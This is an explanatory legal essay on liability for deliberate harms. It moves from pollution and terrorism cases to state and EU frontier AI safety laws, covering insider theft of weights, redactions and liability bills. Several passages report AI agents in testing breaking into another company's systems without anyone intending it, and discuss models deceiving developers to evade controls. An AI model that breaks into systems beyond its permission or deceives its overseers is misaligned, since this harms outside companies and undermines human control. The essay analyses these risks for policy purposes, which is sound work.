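In pollution cases, the government or a neighbour may not need to prove negligence. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, usually called Superfund, makes owners and operators pay to clean up hazardous substances even if they were careful. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 does much the same for oil spills.

Both acts have a defence for harm that a third party caused. Under section 107(b) of the Superfund law, the company has to prove that:

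- the third party was the only cause
- the company handled the substance with due care
- it took "precautions against foreseeable acts or omissions of any such third party" and against their foreseeable consequences

The Oil Pollution Act has nearly the same conditions. A company can also lose that defence by failing to report the spill or refusing to cooperate with the clean-up.

Suppose a vandal opens a storage tank. The company's defence would probably fail if it knew that trespassers used a hole in its fence and left the hole unrepaired. The defence would have a much better chance if the vandal cut through good locks at a site with no history of trouble. The test is similar to the one for negligence, except that the company has to prove it was careful.

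Neither act counts a company's own employees as third parties, and both also exclude many contractors. A company whose employee dumps a tank of waste into a river out of spite can't use the third-party defence, however carefully it supervised its staff. Kelco escaped liability under negligence law because its employee's crime was her own act, but the clean-up laws treat an employee's sabotage much more like the company's own accident.

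The separate defence for acts of war doesn't explicitly require precautions, but war must be the only cause. In 2014 the Second Circuit applied this defence to a developer's claim for the cost of removing World Trade Center dust from a nearby building, and held that the September 11 attacks were an act of war under the Superfund law. The President and Congress had responded to those attacks with military force. The decision doesn't make every terrorist attack an act of war, and sabotage by an angry employee or a lone arsonist would almost certainly not qualify.

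These laws mainly cover clean-up, damage to nature and, for oil, certain property and business losses. A neighbour with injured lungs would usually still have to sue for negligence.

### Testing "as responsible"

The strongest objection to treating sabotage exactly like an accident is that operators can't control attackers. In these rulings, the courts didn't treat this as a complete excuse, because they considered what the defendant could control. Airlines could decide what went on board, while fertiliser makers could do little about what happened after a sale. By the same test, a plant has a duty to take care with its stock, locks and alarms.

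The burden of taking precautions limits the duty without removing it. Ending public parking at the World Trade Center would have meant giving up 400 of its 2,000 spaces, which may have been too much to ask. A court could still expect less burdensome measures, as long as they would have worked. In 1993, however, a guard at the entrance to the parking lot might never have met the terrorists, because they stopped on a ramp without entering a lot.

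The state's role in security is a good reason to limit how much a private company must pay. Congress did this after September 11 by capping the liability of the airlines and others at their insurance cover. The immunity that the Port Authority received is harder to defend as a general policy. New York's courts had earlier held the state liable, as a landlord, for leaving a dormitory's outer doors unlocked before a student was raped. An agency that neglects a simple lock may therefore have to pay damages, while one that studies a threat at length and decides against a barrier may not. Victims of the second agency may reasonably object that it avoids liability because of research that did little to protect them.

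Hindsight is a serious problem in all these cases, because after a disaster people remember the report that was right and forget the rest. The planning office's report listed the 1993 attack as "Option Nine", so readers in 1985 saw it among several other possibilities. The World Trade Center received about 350 bomb threats and scares between 1983 and 1992, and only two involved the car park. In 1991 another consultant scored the car park 7 on a vulnerability scale that ran to 350, and gave the concourse the full 350. But several advisers had independently picked out the car park, and some had proposed specific remedies, so hindsight doesn't explain all the evidence the jury saw.

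Together, the cases support a duty of reasonable care against foreseeable deliberate acts. The duty becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows, and it covers only what the company can control. Sandman is right that the duty applies to sabotage as well as accidents. He is partly right about blame. A company that ignored a specific warning may deserve as much blame as one that ignored a leaking valve, but a company with no warning usually deserves less. He is mostly wrong about liability under negligence law, because a criminal's act can still end the company's liability. But he is close to right about liability for sabotage by employees under the clean-up laws.

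A regulation that leaves out deliberate acts also doesn't necessarily protect a company from liability. Hellerstein noted that a New York building owner must correct specific fire hazards even after complying with every applicable code. EPA never established whether the Clean Air Act's general duty clause covers attacks, but a neighbour's lawsuit wouldn't depend on the answer.

### Records that show reasonable care

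After an attack, a company has to show what it knew and why it acted as it did. The bombing case suggests keeping at least the following:

- the threats it considered, who assessed them, and what evidence they had
- each recommendation, with its cost and the harm it was meant to prevent
- the decision on each one, the reasons, and the name of the person who made it
- any cheaper measure it adopted instead, with proof that somebody installed and tested it
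- a date for looking at the decision again, and a note that new managers have read the file

According to Lippman, the Port Authority's director and the World Trade Center's executive director at the time of the bombing did not learn of the earlier reports until afterwards. A court can still treat a warning as proof that the organisation knew of the risk, even if nobody passed the warning on.

Risk assessments also need to be consistent. The planning office's report of November 1985 called public parking "a definite security risk" but rated the risk of a car bomb there as low. The court that ruled in 2008 relied on the warning, while the majority in the 2011 decision relied on the rating. If the office meant that an attack was unlikely but would be terrible, it should have said so.

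A company can still be liable if its managers write nothing down. They may conclude that this is safer, and in the short term they could be right, since the victims' best evidence was the Port Authority's own paperwork, and a private company couldn't count on the Port Authority's immunity. Under section 448, though, a company can be liable for what it should have realised as well as for what it knew. Outsiders may also have warned it in writing; Scotland Yard's concerns, for example, reached the Port Authority. And a company that relies on the third-party defence has to prove that it took precautions, which is hard without records.

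A related mistake is to record a danger only for self-protection. In *Worst Case Scenarios*, Sandman describes organisations that mention a frightening possibility once or twice in a little-read technical report and then stop talking about it. If disaster follows, they can say they didn't suppress the information, but in a negligence case the report could prove that they foresaw the danger and did nothing.

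A lawsuit can also expose written studies. The Port Authority argued that handing over its reports would reveal remaining weaknesses. A court-appointed official read them in private, recommended releasing those about the car park, and held back those about other sites. The trial judge followed this advice and imposed a confidentiality order. The arrangement survived, but only after two rounds of appeals. Keeping each site's study in its own file can make such a separation easier. A company can also commission a study through its lawyers, which may keep some of their advice out of court. This doesn't make the underlying facts secret, and it does harm if the engineers who could fix a weakness never see the study.

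The most damaging record is probably an urgent recommendation with no reply. A company can reject advice and still have acted reasonably, especially if another expert disagreed or the measure wouldn't have worked. It should write down its reason at the time, because a jury may not believe a reason first given after the attack.

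## Deliberate misuse and sabotage in rules for advanced AI

The newest laws on worst-case risks cover the most capable AI models, which can write computer code, answer specialist questions in chemistry and biology, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Legislators worry that such a model could help someone kill many people, or could cause serious harm without being told to. Several laws therefore require developers to assess these risks and publish part of the results.

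California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced the original text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act and a July 2025 code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply.

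The state laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU uses a threshold one-tenth as high, 10²⁵ operations, to presume that a model needs the strictest treatment.

### Which deliberate harms count

Whether the Clean Air Act covers an attack depends on the word "unanticipated". The AI laws are much clearer. The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster has to involve the model doing at least one of these things:

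- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The first item is clearly about misuse, and the legislature mentions "malicious uses and malfunctions" together in its findings. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

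The second item is narrower than it looks because it depends on whether a human is supervising the model. If a criminal tells an AI model to attack a hospital's computers and leaves it unsupervised, the attack probably counts, but it probably doesn't if the criminal directs each step and the model only supplies the code, even though the patients suffer the same harm. For weapons, expert-level help from the model is enough, whether or not a human is supervising.

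Some familiar attacks may also fall outside the list. A fertiliser bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City does not normally count as a chemical weapon. A person who asks a model how to make a chlorine tank leak might be trying to release a chemical weapon, but a court could decide that a tank at a waterworks is not a weapon. The state laws therefore don't clearly cover AI help with the sabotage that chemical rules leave out.

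The EU's approach to cyberattacks is broader. Under its code, developers should consider whether a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks directed by people. The code also covers weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people.

None of these laws describes an attacker the way the design basis threat does for nuclear plants. Each developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous enough to require action and how to test for them. Companies can therefore adapt as the technology changes, but two companies with similar models can assume very different attackers.

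### Limits and carve-outs

The state laws count a disaster only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose that a model helps with 30 separate attacks, each of which kills 10 people:

- total deaths: 30 × 10 = 300
- deaths in the largest single incident: 10

None of the attacks reaches the threshold on its own, although together they kill six times as many people as it requires. The EPA's rule has a similar weakness because it counts one vessel at a time. A threshold is still useful, since without one the developer would have to assess every fraud and assault that a model might assist.

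The laws also exclude risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, as long as the source is not another AI model of this kind. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exemption among the changes made to the bill. The exemption is reasonable when a model repeats a paragraph from a textbook, but it should not apply when a model collects facts from twenty obscure papers and puts them in the right order, because the collection may be far more useful to an attacker than the separate facts. A court could use the word "form" to make this distinction, but the laws don't settle the question.

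The exemptions also cover lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

These state laws don't require any security agency to approve a model before its release. Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. These bodies mostly receive documents and incident reports, and it isn't clear how much expertise they have in weapons or hacking.

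| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties in force; the code is voluntary |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Same as California | Same as California | Same four types of weapon, without the "expert-level" test |
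| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Same as California | Same as California | Includes help for human attackers |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California | Significant impact at scale, with no fixed number |
| Main carve-outs | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | Same as California | Same as California | Research and testing before a model reaches the market; some military and security uses |
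| Theft or tampering by insiders | Developer describes its protection of unreleased models | Same, "in detail" | Same as California | Signatories' security goals must cover insiders |
| What the public version can omit | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same as California | Same as California | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive business information |
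| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

### Insiders and company policies

A thief can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anybody with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An insider who alters the weights could instead change how the model behaves for legitimate users.

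All three state laws require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". This requirement covers insiders, but the laws don't set a minimum level of protection. The requirement also doesn't mention other forms of sabotage, such as switching off the filter that blocks questions about weapons.

The duty to report is weaker still, because theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee sold a model to a terrorist group, the developer might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. According to the committee analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. This seems a mistake for theft, because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the model, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

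Because the laws leave so much to developers, the important details are in the companies' own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has separate safeguards for malicious users and for models that act against their developer's wishes. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

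In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was preparing to apply a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, to a new model for the first time. Shortly before doing so, it narrowed the wording of the standard, which no longer required protection against employees who had access, or could request access, to the systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that this could exclude a large number of staff, and criticised the company for lowering the requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic considered the change minor and called the excluded employees "sophisticated insiders".

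Greenblatt's first objection is strong. The excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal a model, much as a worker beside an open mixing tank is best placed to contaminate food. But every security standard has to exclude some threats, and if Anthropic could not yet stop these employees, it was more honest to narrow its promise than to make one it couldn't keep. The timing is harder to defend, because a standard does little to constrain a company that can revise it days before being tested against it.

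Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Readers would need to check those documents as well as the policy to learn which insiders the company now plans for.

SB 53 was not in force in May 2025. If it had been, it would not have prevented the change. It would have required Anthropic to justify the change in public only if the change was "material", and the company and its critic disagreed about whether it was.

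### Redactions and outside readers

The state laws let developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason allows, and keep the full version for five years. This requirement resembles the advice that chemical companies should admit what they have left out. It also helps readers tell security redactions from commercial ones if the developer labels each redaction separately.

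The developer decides what to redact, and California does not require anyone outside the company to read the full version. A redaction that hides something embarrassing could therefore stay in place for years.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, though the developer may keep them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as one of the main differences from the other states' laws.

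The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. If the framework ignores a certain type of insider, the developer could pass the audit without protecting against that insider. The state also appears to see less than the auditor, because the developer sends the state the redacted report. A regulator that suspected an improper redaction would have trouble checking.

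Developers that sign the EU code give the EU's AI Office their full framework and model reports, but they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Incident reports are mostly secret in the United States. California, New York and Illinois exempt them from public-records requests. Each state will publish an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

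### The "intervening human actor" clause

The first version of the RAISE Act treated misuse quite differently. As set out in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless it passed three tests:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm.
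2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. Somebody could reasonably have prevented it. (A longer extract appears in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill.)

These tests resemble those courts use to decide whether a criminal's act ends a company's liability. They are defensible in a lawsuit, where a jury knows who attacked, how they did it and what the developer could have done. They work much less well in a definition of the risks developers should assess beforehand.

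The word "probable" is the main difficulty. Suppose that a model has 10 million users, and each has one chance in 5 million of attempting a mass attack with its help in a given year:

- expected attempts: 10,000,000 × 1/5,000,000 = 2 a year
- chance of at least one attempt: about 86%

An attempt by any particular user is extremely improbable, but an attempt by somebody is very likely. The developer could have argued for judging probability per user, and its critics for judging it across all users. Even across all users, a 10% chance of an attack that kills thousands might not be "probable", though it would clearly be worth preparing for. New York's appeal court took a different approach in the 1993 bombing case, when it said that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be to justify precautions.

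Under the third test, if no reasonable precaution could stop a certain kind of misuse, the resulting harm might not have counted as the developer's. But the public and the emergency services particularly need to know about dangers that the developer can't prevent.

The amendment removed the clause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), it also dropped the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" wording and adopted California's definition. The risk must now be foreseeable and material, and the model's contribution must be material, whether or not a human attacker is involved.

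The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now says that it doesn't prevent a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. Illinois has no equivalent clause. This is a better place for the argument, because a developer can blame an attacker after a disaster but can't leave the risk out of its assessment on the grounds that an attacker would be involved.

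### Whether developers should pay for misuse

The New York and Illinois laws don't give victims a new right to sue, but they leave existing rights in place, so a victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have changed that. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* protects a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it. In return, the developer must publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on each new model. An agreement that lets a federal agency test its models can replace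 some of these requirements.

OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that the approach reduces serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Another argument for a shield is that a developer can't know what each of its millions of users is planning, and one terrible crime could bankrupt a company that had behaved sensibly. A developer safe from lawsuits might also study misuse more openly, without worrying that its warnings could become evidence.

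Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and was supporting a different bill, opposed this one and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors with no such rivalry also criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company's highly dangerous activity causes harm, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, said the bill gave near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

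The threshold also has the absurd effect of making it harder for victims to sue when an attack injures more people. If a developer carelessly released a model without its usual safeguards and somebody used it to make a chemical weapon, 99 injured people could sue for negligence, but if the attack injured 100, they could sue only if the developer was reckless. SB 3444 also has no public fund for victims like the one Congress set up after the September 11 attacks.

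The strength of the argument about control depends on how the developer supplies the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, but one that lets anybody download the weights has little control afterwards, like a fertiliser maker after a sale. It did, however, choose to release them. The bill would protect some careless developers. A fairer law might protect only those who can prove that they took reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, roughly as the third-party defence does for hazardous waste.

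Munis reported in April 2026 that experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it does not appear to have become law. Six weeks later the legislature passed SB 315, which has no liability shield. The House vote was 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Several proposals in Congress would make developers more liable. The AI LEAD Act, according to an unofficial copy on congress.wiki, would let people bring claims over a product that is unreasonably dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". This reverses the approach of New York's deleted clause by requiring developers to design for such misuse. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would also make developers liable for harm, but would treat a business that deploys an AI product and intentionally misuses it as a developer too (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping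 Changes To AI Liability*). If the original developer and the deploying business both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would replace the three states' safety laws with federal rules on planning, incident reports and outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier to sue developers.

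None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described their approach to AI as still unclear. A developer should therefore prepare for the state laws while watching for a federal one that could replace them.

### Events that are neither accident nor attack

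In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person intended them to.

This was very much like an attack for Hugging Face but closer to an accident for OpenAI, because nobody had wanted it to happen. Chemical rules can usually separate attacks from accidents because a saboteur, unlike a leaking valve, means to do harm and can look for a way around the safeguards. An AI agent can look for a way around them even when no human means any harm.

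Assessors should therefore treat such an agent as an attacker when they judge the safeguards. But the questions about the company's conduct are those investigators ask after an accident, such as whether the company isolated the test properly and whether anybody was watching.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Its definition fits this kind of event quite well, because it includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, whether or not a person intended them. But a break-in that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion would be too small to count as a catastrophe, though it would show that a catastrophic risk might exist.

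For the same reason, OpenAI might not have had to file an incident report. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Even if no one is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count. A hacking test is not necessarily designed for that purpose, so whether OpenAI had to report would depend on what the agents did and what the test was for.

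New York and Illinois will apply the same definitions from January 2027. They give developers less time to report, but the deadline applies only to reportable events. All three states also require large developers to send regulators, normally every three months, confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. A break-in during a test should affect those assessments, so regulators might learn about it that way, but the company that was broken into might not.

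The EU code fits better because it calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model, even if no one was hurt. However, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the exemption applies to an unreleased model.

The liability bills would lead to opposite results if an event like this did enormous damage. Under SB 3444, the victims might have nobody to sue, because there would be no human attacker and the developer would be immune unless it had been reckless. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would give developers a complete defence when a system merely performs worse than its user expected, but only if the same conduct by an adult human of sound mind would not have been negligent, a deliberate wrong or a crime. Hacking into another company would usually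 be a crime, so the developer could not use this defence.

The states could require a report whenever a model breaks into a system without permission or somebody steals its weights, even if nobody is hurt. That would close the reporting gap without the states having to decide whether such events are accidents or attacks.
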